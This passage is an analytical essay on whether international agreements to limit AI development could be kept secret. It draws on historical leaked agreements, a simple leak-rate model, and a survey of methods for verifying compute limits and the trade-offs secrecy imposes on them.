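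The accord deals with the companies' own safety practices, so it contains less that a foreign government could use, and the companies obviously wanted credit for it. It is no more binding than the framework, but in early December the signatories set deadlines for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Anyone can point out a missed deadline, whereas only the government and the companies concerned can tell whether a developer has skipped a review under the framework.

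## What happens to an agreement after it is exposed

Exposure ends some secret agreements and barely affects others. OpenAI dropped its secret exit terms within about a week of the first news report. The gist of the White House framework leaked on the day officials presented it to companies, but officials were still approving trusted partners six weeks later. Anyone thinking of making a secret agreement would benefit from considering whether it is likely to survive exposure.

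### How exposure does damage

Public anger is the most familiar danger, especially when leaders have just promised voters the opposite of what they agreed in private. Anger among voters in one country can be enough to end an agreement, because it fails if any essential party pulls out.

Allies may resent being left out as much as they dislike the terms. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, after months of secret talks. Australia dropped a large contract for French submarines, and France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra. They returned within weeks and the plan went ahead, but the European Union postponed trade talks with Australia. Japan or Britain might react similarly to a secret agreement between the United States and China to limit AI.

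A rival that learns of an agreement can punish the weakest party to it, or act before it takes effect. If three countries secretly agreed that in six months they would stop selling a certain machine to a fourth, a leak would give the fourth time to stock up first.

People can also go to court over an agreement once they know about it. After Snowden's disclosures, campaigners challenged Britain's use of communications that the NSA had collected. In February 2015 a British tribunal ruled that the arrangement had breached human rights law, because the public had no way of knowing the rules. The tribunal also held that the arrangement had become lawful once the government disclosed some of the rules during the case, and the sharing continued.

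The parties may also blame each other for the leak. Suppose two governments are equally likely to be the source, and each runs an internal investigation that would catch a leaker half the time. A government that finds nobody should put the chance that the leak came from its partner at two in three. If the partner finds nobody either, each will reasonably suspect the other. Leak investigations often fail, so this could happen even when both governments are honest.

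### The Hoare–Laval plan

Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, which imposed economic sanctions on Italy that did not cover oil. British voters strongly supported the League. Holt's *‘No more Hoares to Paris’* reports that in an unofficial national poll published that June, about ten million people favoured economic sanctions against an aggressor and only 635,000 opposed them. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, promised to stand by the League and won a general election on 14 November.

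Three weeks later his foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, stopped in Paris on the way to a holiday in Switzerland and agreed peace terms with the French premier, Pierre Laval. The terms would have put two thirds of Abyssinia under Italian control, which Holt thinks was more than Italy had conquered by then. Italy would have gained some territory outright, and Italian officials would have done much of the governing in a large southern zone where Abyssinia kept formal sovereignty. In exchange, Abyssinia would have got a port and a corridor to the sea.

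Hoare defended the plan in Parliament (Hansard, 1935). He said that neither he nor Laval liked many of its features. But the League was about to discuss an oil embargo, which Italy might have treated as an act of war, and he saw no other basis for starting peace talks.

Newspapers had the terms on 9 December, the day after the two men finished. Baldwin told the Commons that Hoare's letter reached him at breakfast that morning and that the leak followed almost immediately. He said the Cabinet thought the plan went too far and wanted to change it, but there was no time, and he felt he had to support a colleague who was not there to explain himself. So the leak at first helped the plan, because it led ministers to approve terms they disliked.

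Their approval lasted nine days. Bishops condemned the plan, members of Parliament received a flood of letters, and 59 Conservatives signed a motion against their own government's policy. By 14 December the proposals were regarded as dead at the League's headquarters in Geneva, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. Several ministers cited public opinion when the Cabinet met on 18 December, and Hoare resigned. The next day Baldwin called the proposals "absolutely and completely dead". Laval survived a censure vote by 296 to 276, but his government fell in January.

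Some people at the time blamed the leak for all the trouble and thought the plan would have been accepted if it had been presented better. Clement Attlee, the leader of the opposition, mocked this idea in the same debate. According to Hansard, he compared it to complaining that a traitor had forgotten the kiss, when the real offence was the betrayal. He called the leak "very fortunate", because otherwise the terms might have gone to Geneva in Britain's name before the British public had heard of them.

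Attlee was probably right about the plan. Hoare and Laval had to put it to Italy, Abyssinia and the League, so it could have stayed secret for only a few more days, and the terms would have been just as unpopular. But with those extra days, the Cabinet might have softened the plan or quietly refused it. The recent election also made the damage worse. Holt suggests that a government halfway through its term might have reacted differently.

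### The UKUSA agreement

In March 1946 Britain and the United States signed the UKUSA agreement to share information from intercepted communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. According to Newsday, the two original parties promised not to tell any third party about the agreement.

A former NSA analyst described the UKUSA intelligence alliance in an American magazine in 1972, and its existence was common knowledge long before GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, acknowledged it in 2006. The original text of the agreement stayed secret for 64 years, until the American and British governments published it in June 2010 with related papers from 1940 to 1956. NSA's announcement, *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), said that the five member countries were still working together.

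Three years later, Snowden's documents showed how much the five agencies collected and shared. Campaigners complained on Common Dreams (2014) that the alliance's existence had been mostly secret until then. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2010 publication, but the campaigners were right that the public still could not read the current agreement. When Privacy International, a British campaign group, and a Yale Law School clinic sued for it in 2017, the newest public version dated from 1955 (Kim and Perlin, 2019, *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*).

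The papers released in that lawsuit help explain why publication did so little harm. An NSA review from 1985 says the main agreement was so general that only a few names had needed changing. The details were in appendices and memoranda, and much of the work was divided up through personal contact, with nothing formal written down. A 1993 memo says that no single document described the exchange in enough detail, and that listing everything the agencies shared would take too much work. Reading the 1946 text would therefore have revealed little about what the agencies were doing decades later.

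The agencies also had strong reasons to continue. GCHQ had direct access to NSA computers, and each agency had staff working inside the other. They didn't always trust each other. An undated NSA paper includes a complaint that a GCHQ official had lobbied to put a British employee in a post that would have revealed operations the NSA did not share. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister in the 1980s, said he had learned only from a book how deeply his country was involved. He called it an outrage that ministers had been told so little, but New Zealand stayed in the alliance.

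Snowden's disclosures did not stop the sharing either. Kim and Perlin describe an NSA directive on access to American intelligence for staff from partner countries. The agency revised it in December 2013, six months after the first disclosures, and again in 2015. Privacy International reports that other records suggest the five countries amended their agreement in the 2000s, but that the details are still secret.

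UKUSA was fairly easy to defend in public because most voters in the five countries did not object to close allies sharing intelligence. Much of the anger in 2013 was about whose communications the agencies were collecting. The US Congress responded by ending the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, but it left the alliance alone.

### The chip-equipment understanding of 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions depended on Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies could have developed replacements for the American machines. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China would probably have needed decades to replace those machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

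The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on 27 January 2023. The Japan Times (2023) reported it within a day, citing unnamed sources who said there was no plan to announce it. Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, had already said that the public would hear about any agreement in a "very limited way". An American official soon confirmed the deal, according to Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions*.

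The details were better protected. CSIS tried to work them out from the products Dutch and Japanese companies sold, the American rules of October 2022 and Dutch export law. It concluded that the deal probably covered two kinds of lithography machine, which print circuit patterns on chips: extreme ultraviolet machines and immersion machines, the more advanced of the older type. The Dutch rules published that summer covered roughly those machines, although they left out some older immersion models at first.

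The governments then carried out the deal through their own laws. The Dutch trade minister told parliament about the plan on 8 March, in a letter that was not expected to name China, the South China Morning Post reported. Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment at the end of March. The Netherlands published its rules on 30 June, and they took effect on 1 September. The minister gave national security as the reason and said companies needed time to adapt, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The three governments have not published a joint text.

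CSIS thought the governments were keeping quiet mainly to make Chinese retaliation less likely. If so, their silence worked only partly. On 3 July 2023 China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and like them it cited national security and named no target. Chinese customers also bought a lot of equipment before the governments' rules took effect. Their share of machine sales at ASML, the main Dutch manufacturer, rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 46 per cent in the third, although ASML said it was mostly filling older orders.

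Neither government withdrew from the agreement after it was exposed. In February 2026, American lawmakers from both parties were asking for wider controls on sales to China, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026). The early leak probably made little difference, because the rules had to be published anyway for exporters to follow them. The parties always expected the main results to become public, and were hiding the bargaining and the link between their separate rules.

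### Denying what everyone knows

Official silence can help an agreement last long after it is widely known. It did so for the understandings the United States had with Japan about nuclear-armed ships and with Israel about Israel's nuclear weapons.

Researchers have studied the effects of exposure mainly in covert action, such as sabotage or secret support for rebels. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that a government can still benefit from refusing to acknowledge an operation when hardly anybody believes the denial, which they call implausible deniability. An article on Oxford University Press's OUPblog explains that covert action has several audiences and can be exposed to different degrees. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) looks at Russian operations since the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Independent investigators can now often show who was responsible,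 but de Buchet argues that the loss of secrecy has also given Russia new ways to act against NATO without starting a war.

Other governments can ignore an unconfirmed report of an agreement if responding would hurt their interests. That is harder after a minister has confirmed it on television. China's leaders knew whom the Dutch rules were aimed at, but the three governments involved had made no public declaration that China had to answer.

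An agreement is harder to deny than a covert operation, because all the parties have to keep up the denial. Denial is also easier if none of them has to publish a text. On 10 December 1935 British ministers told the Commons that press reports of the Hoare–Laval terms differed in substance from the terms themselves. Within days the government had to publish the terms, and Attlee could point out that the reports had been substantially correct.

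### What a leak would cost

A simple model, with invented values for the benefits and harms, illustrates how much depends on whether an agreement survives exposure. Suppose an agreement gives one party a benefit b each year, and exposure would do that party a one-time harm K through anger, retaliation or lost trust. The leak rate is λ, and the party discounts future benefits and harms at a rate r per year.

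If exposure ends the deal, the benefits last only as long as the secret. The chance that it is still secret after t years is exp(−λt), so the leak rate works like an addition to the discount rate, and the expected benefits are worth b/(r + λ). The expected cost of exposure, discounted in the same way, is λK/(r + λ). The deal is therefore worth

(b − λK)/(r + λ),

which is positive only if λ is below b/K. If the deal continues after exposure, the benefits are worth b/r however soon it leaks, and the total is

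b/r − λK/(r + λ).

The table assumes that b = 1, K = 5 and r = 0.05, so the loss from exposure equals five years of benefits. It uses the highest leak rate per person that Grimes estimated.

| Insiders | λ | Value if exposure ends the deal | Value if the deal continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 11.8 | 18.4 |
| About 800 | 0.20 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | −2.7 | 15.5 |

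With ten insiders, the deal will probably never leak, so it hardly matters whether it would survive exposure. With 2,000, the deal is worth making only if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of surviving exposure.

The model leaves out some important connections. The anger that makes K large also makes the deal more likely to end. Insiders are more likely to leak a deal they find shameful, so λ may be highest for the deals least able to survive exposure. The yearly benefit could fall after exposure, for example if a rival finds a way around the agreement. Each party has its own b and K, so a deal can be worth keeping for one government even when it is impossible for another.

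### Would each party still want it in public?

When many people have to know about an agreement, the most important question is whether each party would still want it if it became public. The three cases fit this. The British government could not defend the Hoare–Laval plan after the election it had just fought. The Five Eyes governments could defend sharing intelligence with allies, and the Dutch and Japanese governments were willing to put their export controls into law.

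Three cases can't prove a rule, and it can be much easier to say that the parties wanted a deal once it has survived than to tell beforehand. Baldwin, an experienced politician who had just spent weeks talking to voters, admitted that he had not expected people to see the plan as a matter of conscience and honour. The number of parties also matters. If each government has an 80 per cent chance of standing by an exposed deal, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 64 per cent for two governments and 33 per cent for five.

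A more serious objection is that some useful deals are possible only because they are hidden at first. In the Jupiter missile trade of 1962, for example, Kennedy might not have found a deal in time if he had insisted on one he could defend openly that week.

But the missile trade brought most of its benefit at once, and a later leak could not reverse the removal of the missiles. If the benefit of such a deal is a single amount B, the deal is worth B − λK/(r + λ), even if exposure ends all further cooperation. With nine insiders at Grimes's highest rate, the expected loss from exposure is only about 4 per cent of K. The parties can make such a deal even if they would not agree to it publicly at the time, as long as they can finish it before anyone finds out.

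A standing limit on training compute would bring its benefits year by year. Secrecy might help two governments negotiate one, as it helped with the chip-equipment deal, but they would still have to be able to defend the limit if it became public while they were relying on it.

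## Verifying an agreement that outsiders do not know about

Two governments that agree to limit their AI development will each want evidence that the other is complying. A standing limit on training compute needs checks for as long as it lasts. Inspectors have to visit data centres, local staff have to let them in, and analysts have to keep records of what they find. Many of these people need to know the limit, which makes them insiders.

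Suppose 100 people know about a secret limit, and each leaks at the highest rate that Grimes estimated (p = 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ a year). The leak rate λ is 0.0245 a year, so the median time until a leak, 0.69/λ, is 28 years. The two governments then start inspecting 20 data centres. If ten inspectors and ten local staff have to know at each site, and another 100 people translate, keep records and analyse results, the number of insiders rises to 600. λ rises to 0.147 a year, and the median falls to 4.7 years. At Grimes's lowest value of p, the median with 600 insiders would still be about 280 years. Whatever p is, the inspections cut the median to a sixth of what it was.

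The added risk of exposure may be worth accepting. If exposure would end the agreement, the 500 extra insiders add about 0.12 a year to the rate at which it ends. If an agreement without inspections would collapse through cheating or suspicion once every five years on average, a rate of 0.2 a year, inspections would help if they removed more than about 60 per cent of that risk. If it would collapse only once in 20 years, a rate of 0.05, inspections would do more harm than good even if they stopped all cheating.

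Governments could try to hide the agreement from the inspectors too. The US State Department already checks how foreign buyers use American defence exports, and an inspector on a similar programme for chips could collect the figures needed to verify a secret limit without knowing that the limit existed. But the inspector would miss any breach that the checklist didn't cover. The pretext would also have to be believable in both countries, and it would be hard to explain why Chinese officials were counting chips in Texas.

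### What the parties lose by hiding the rule

When a treaty is public, people with no official role can help to enforce it. This idea dates from the late 1950s, and Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, revived it for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, used the term "societal verification" for monitoring of compliance by the whole community, or large parts of it, alongside technical inspection. He thought inspections that were 90 to 95 per cent effective would do for most weapons, but not for a complete nuclear ban, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail the others. So he wanted every citizen to have the right and duty to report violations by their own government to an international authority.

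For people to report violations, the rule has to be public, partly because telling a foreign body about your country's secret weapons is normally treason. Rotblat wanted the treaty itself to oblige governments to change their laws so that reporting a violation was legal and hiding one was illegal. He quotes an earlier proposal by Lewis Bohn that would also have required governments to publicise these laws and treated a failure to do so as a major violation. People also have to know what counts as a violation. An engineer who sees a large training run has no reason to report it unless she knows that runs of that size are illegal.

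Some evidence suggests that people would report violations. In a 1958 poll in six countries, at least half of those asked in each said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. But the question was hypothetical, all six countries were democracies, and scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples. Rotblat also worried that a government planning to cheat could discredit the system by flooding it with false reports.

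A secret agreement can still have a reporting channel, but only people who know about the agreement can use it. Suppose 200 engineers work on a training run that the agreement forbids, and each engineer who knows this has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it. If all of them know, the chance of at least one report within a year is 87 per cent. If only five know, the chance is 5 per cent, and the cheating government can choose five who are less likely to report.

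Outside researchers would still find data centres in satellite images, but they wouldn't know which ones broke a limit. Courts couldn't help much either, because a government bound by the rule of law can't punish a company for breaking an unpublished rule. Allies couldn't impose sanctions over a deal they hadn't heard of. A party that caught the other cheating could threaten to publish the agreement, which might frighten a government with more to lose from exposure, but publishing it would expose both parties.

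Secrecy would most undermine limits on research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could verify compliance with a ban on research that makes frontier models more capable. He cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100 chips. Clusters that small are practically invisible from outside, so inspectors would depend heavily on people. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers at thousands to tens of thousands, and they would need to know what the ban covered to obey it. With 10,000 insiders and Grimes's highest leak rate, the median time to a leak would be less than four months.

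A public ban also deters some research even without inspectors. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of the previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. He calls the figure speculative. A secret ban would have none of this effect.

### What each side can check by itself

Spies, satellites and intercepted messages work whether or not an agreement is public. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they require. A state does not need the other side's permission to look for data centres from above, monitor electricity use, study customs records or follow payments for chips. These methods suit a secret agreement because intelligence agencies already use them on their rivals. Most analysts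 could carry on as before, and a few people who knew about the limit could check the analysts' reports against it.

Some arms treaties have relied almost entirely on what each side could see for itself. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but failed to agree on armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), every nuclear weapons agreement before 1987 also relied on each side's own observations.

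The same chips in a data centre can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Harack and colleagues therefore think that a state's own intelligence gathering can help check compliance with rules on computation but can't replace the other side's cooperation. They also point out that a state may not dare to use what it finds for fear of exposing its source, much as the United States let the spy Ted Hall go to protect its own. A secret agreement makes this worse because the state could show its evidence only to the government it has been spying on.

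### The proposed methods, one by one

Most other verification methods need the help of the state being inspected. Some are possible today, but most of those that would require telling the fewest additional people about the agreement need more research.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Could it work in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's own intelligence | In use | Yes |
| Chip registry | Possible now by hand; secure remote tracking is still in development | Only for large owners |
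| Regular on-site inspections | Possible now | With difficulty |
| Challenge inspections | Possible now, but states have never used the best-known right to them | Hardly |
| Power and network measurement | Instruments exist; reliable interpretation is research | Yes, once technicians have installed the devices |
| Rerunning declared training | Research | Yes, with a small staff |
| Cryptographic proofs | Usable for commercial secrets; not yet trusted for state secrets | Yes, with a small staff |
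| Interviews with researchers | Possible now | Only with insiders |

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is, which limits how many can be in hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin at once by sending people to count chips and install cameras. Later, chips could report their location by measuring how long messages take to reach servers in known places. A state that extracted the secret key inside a chip could fake the chip's location, so this method needs more secure hardware.

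If even a small number of chips counts as dangerous, a registry has to cover too many owners to stay secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. That limit would apply to universities and small companies, which would have to know about it to obey it. A secret registry could cover only a few large owners, perhaps under the pretext of export controls.

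The MIRI draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which would require many inspectors. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors who walk through a data centre to learn little that is sensitive, because they see mainly the building, the equipment and how it is connected. But there are millions of AI chips, and checking them all by hand at short intervals would be impossible. Harack and colleagues would use inspectors to examine a site at the start, recheck parts that had changed, and investigate suspicions.

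Challenge inspections, in which inspectors arrive at short notice at a place the host may not have declared, would be even harder to hide, because the host would have no time to prepare a cover story for the staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections anywhere, and the host may not refuse, but Scher reports that no member has ever demanded one. Perhaps governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Under a secret deal, a private company could also ask what law required it to let the inspectors in.

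Instruments can replace some of the inspectors. Meters can record how much power a group of chips uses, and devices on the network cables can record what the chips send to one another. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would reveal what the chips were doing if a determined state tried to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Once technicians had installed the limit, a small staff could monitor it.

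Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort, because they don't need the most advanced factories. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one type could be designed and tested in under two years, but that most verification methods needed years of work. In 2026, Scher still listed monitoring how chips are used among the methods that needed significant research first. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both on-chip and external devices until that research has made substantial progress.

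Rerunning declared training is a stronger check than measuring it. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the calculation on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small differences between machines. If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, 60 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. Doubling the number of checks takes more computing but hardly any more people, which makes the method attractive for a secret agreement. Both sides would still need a computer centre that each believed the other hadn't tampered with.

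Inspectors can then add up the chip-hours they have confirmed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, those hours would be enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half the limit in MIRI's draft. But the unexplained hours from three such months would be enough to exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to keep a running total.

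Cryptographic methods could let a state prove what it did without showing its secrets. During training, a device computes a short string, called a commitment, from the code, data and model. Changing any of these would change the string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the contents. The other side receives only the string. Later the developer loads the full records into a neutral data centre. There, a program that both sides have inspected checks that the records match the string, tests whether the training complied with the rules, and reports the result. The tests can also stay secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

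Parts of this already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. It relied on confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data hidden while the chip works on it. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today, but he wouldn't rely on it to keep out the United States or China, because its designers weren't trying to stop states of that size. The neutral data centre might also attract attention, since two rivals would have built and guarded it together.

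Interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues rate them, like whistleblower programmes, as relatively simple. Their value depends on whether interviewees can lie without being caught. If the agreement is secret, the questions can also reveal it. A researcher asked whether her team has trained any model above a certain size since March can guess that somebody has set a limit, and roughly when. Inspectors could safely question people who already know about the agreement, but a cheating government would have picked those people for their loyalty.

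Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. If they are right, a government that wanted such a limit sooner would have to use people for the checks that technology can't yet do. The secret would be most at risk in those first years because more people would know about it.

### When inspections reveal too much

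Inspection has other drawbacks besides adding insiders. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. They make this argument with a mathematical model of two states, one of which could secretly build weapons.

Let q be the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. The deal saves the two states an amount S compared with an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. Cheating costs k, and success brings an advantage G over the position of a state that has lost the deal. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the deal can hold only if

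[q + τ(1 − q)]S ≥ qG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapons become visible or because the other side catches the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from trying. With S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and q = 0.1, the chance of detection must be at least 22 per cent per period. If cheating works twice as fast, so that q = 0.2, the chance of detection must be at least 63 per cent. A technology that speeds up covert AI projects would therefore require much closer monitoring, even if the agreed limit stayed the same.

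Inspections raise τ, but they may also reveal where a country's defences are weak. Beyond a certain point, the inspecting side would gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the deal. In the model, openness must therefore be high enough to make cheating too risky and low enough to keep the inspected state safe. If no level does both, no deal is possible. The model implies that if openness did no military harm, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

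The history of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles supports this. Satellites couldn't reliably follow missiles on mobile launchers, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, negotiators settled for inspectors having access to one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not the details of other missiles.

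Harack and colleagues argue that a walk through a data centre reveals little sensitive information. If they are right, AI may be easier to inspect than missiles. But the rules people most want to check concern code, data and models, which companies and armies guard closely. If the same site also does military work, the inspected government has much more to lose. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment before negotiations start.

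Monitoring a secret agreement is limited both by how much it can reveal to the other side and by how many people can know about the agreement. Instruments like the missile sensor help with both limits, because they reveal less than a human visitor and need fewer staff. An independent inspectorate helps only with the first. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could see everything and report only whether a state had complied, but an international agency that answers to dozens of governments could hardly do that without telling them what it was checking.

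### Public rules and confidential data

States usually publish the obligations and protect the information that inspectors collect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked for decades that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, 172 states without nuclear weapons had comprehensive agreements with the agency, and 124 states had accepted additional protocols that gave inspectors more information and access. The standard text is public and requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency and the government concerned normally keep the detailed arrangements for a particular plant confidential.

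The Chemical Weapons Convention has a published annex on protecting confidential information. Staff of the inspecting organisation must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes about breaches. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The rule on logging off computers would have to change for AI, because inspectors would be there to check what the computers are doing.

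New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, openly limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged detailed data twice a year, but the public saw mainly totals. The host country could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like. Russia suspended its part in this process in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. Publishing the rules did not prevent this, but it let other governments and voters see that the checks had stopped.

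With this arrangement, adding inspectors no longer endangers the agreement. If an inspector leaks the number of chips at a site, the operator may be angry and the host may demand tighter rules, but the public already knows that a limit exists. Engineers know what to report, and a court can punish a company that breaks the law. The governments still have to persuade each other that the confidential data won't reach a spy agency.

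### The UN inspectors in Iraq

That promise failed badly in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations publicly required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to carry out inspections. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.

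The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so questions about the concealment could reveal how he was protected. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them after sanctions ended.

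Coe and Vaynman even claim that there would have been no war if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. That is hard to know, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam anyway. Other investigators thought he resisted partly to keep Iran unsure about his weapons. But captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime, so his fear of spying was real, and the CIA had given him good reason for it.

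Iraq could at least make its accusations in public, and American newspapers reported on the spying in early 1999. Under a secret agreement, a government that caught its partner's inspectors spying could complain only in private. If it expelled them, its partner might suspect it of cheating.

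## Which AI safety agreements could be kept confidential

Publishing an agreement also has drawbacks. A leader may be unable to make concessions in front of voters that he would make in private, and some details of AI safety work would help criminals. These drawbacks are serious only for some agreements, so the case for confidentiality depends on what the parties want to hide.

### What secrecy can achieve

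Governments have used secret agreements for respectable purposes. In July 2017, Deeks notes, Russia and the United States secretly agreed to bar Iranian-backed foreign fighters from certain areas of Syria. In 2013 and 2014, Qatar secretly promised its Gulf neighbours that it would limit its help to hostile groups. It could hardly have promised this publicly without admitting that it was helping them. Deeks finds that some of the secret commitments that have become public advanced the purposes of the UN Charter. She doesn't defend all of them, and according to a review of her article in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend each other's work, she also recalls the harm such agreements have done.

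A private deal on AI could help a leader whose public position leaves him little room to compromise. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow down AI development because he says that would help China catch up. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he was still rejecting global rules on 19 November. But the next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, listed an understanding with Xi on military AI among the main achievements of the trip. A president who rejects general rules may therefore still accept a specific agreement with a rival.

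But this mostly requires private talks, not a secret result. In a model the political scientist David Stasavage published in 2004, negotiators whose voters can watch them bargain have a reason to take a hard line to prove their loyalty, even when they privately think a compromise would be better. Negotiating in private removes that reason, and the governments can still publish what they agreed. They need to hide the result only if voters would object to the concession itself, as American officials feared with the Jupiter missiles. Such an agreement is also among the least likely to survive being exposed.

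Secrecy about dangerous technical details is easier to justify. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the US and China should compare methods for testing models for extreme risks, such as how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. He would not let either side explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in fields like biology. Those limits would work as well under a public agreement as under a secret one.

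Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that confidentiality also helps international organisations get evidence of violations. Governments that catch another state breaking the rules often keep quiet to protect their sources, but they will share more with an organisation that can keep their evidence confidential. In related work on the IAEA, Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence after the agency got better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities then fell. They acknowledge that governments with good intelligence gain influence over the organisation by choosing what to hand over.

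The argument would support an AI inspectorate that could receive secret evidence about a hidden data centre. It gives little support for a secret treaty, because the IAEA's existence and main rules are public.

### What secrecy costs

A limit on AI could affect military strength, jobs and some of the world's largest companies. If the limit is secret, voters can't object to it or hold anyone responsible for it. Deeks proposes procedural protections that states could adopt to address this problem. The Case–Zablocki Act already provides one in the United States, but it also increases the number of people who know about an agreement.

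Deeks finds that most known secret commitments respect the law. This is only partly reassuring, because a lawful agreement can still be unwise, and Deeks concedes that a state may sometimes think it can secretly gain a short-term advantage and still look law-abiding in public.

Mistakes also last longer when few people can see them. The US government believed that Japan had agreed to port calls by nuclear-armed ships in a short 1960 record of discussion, but the Japanese government did not clearly share that reading. The two allies relied on different interpretations for three years. In April 1963, Ambassador Reischauer had to explain the American reading to Masayoshi Ohira, the foreign minister, who said he had not known of it. If the document had been public, an opposition politician would probably have asked about the ambiguity within weeks. A secret deal on AI would have more chances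 to go wrong, because it would need definitions of terms like "frontier model" or "training run" in two languages.

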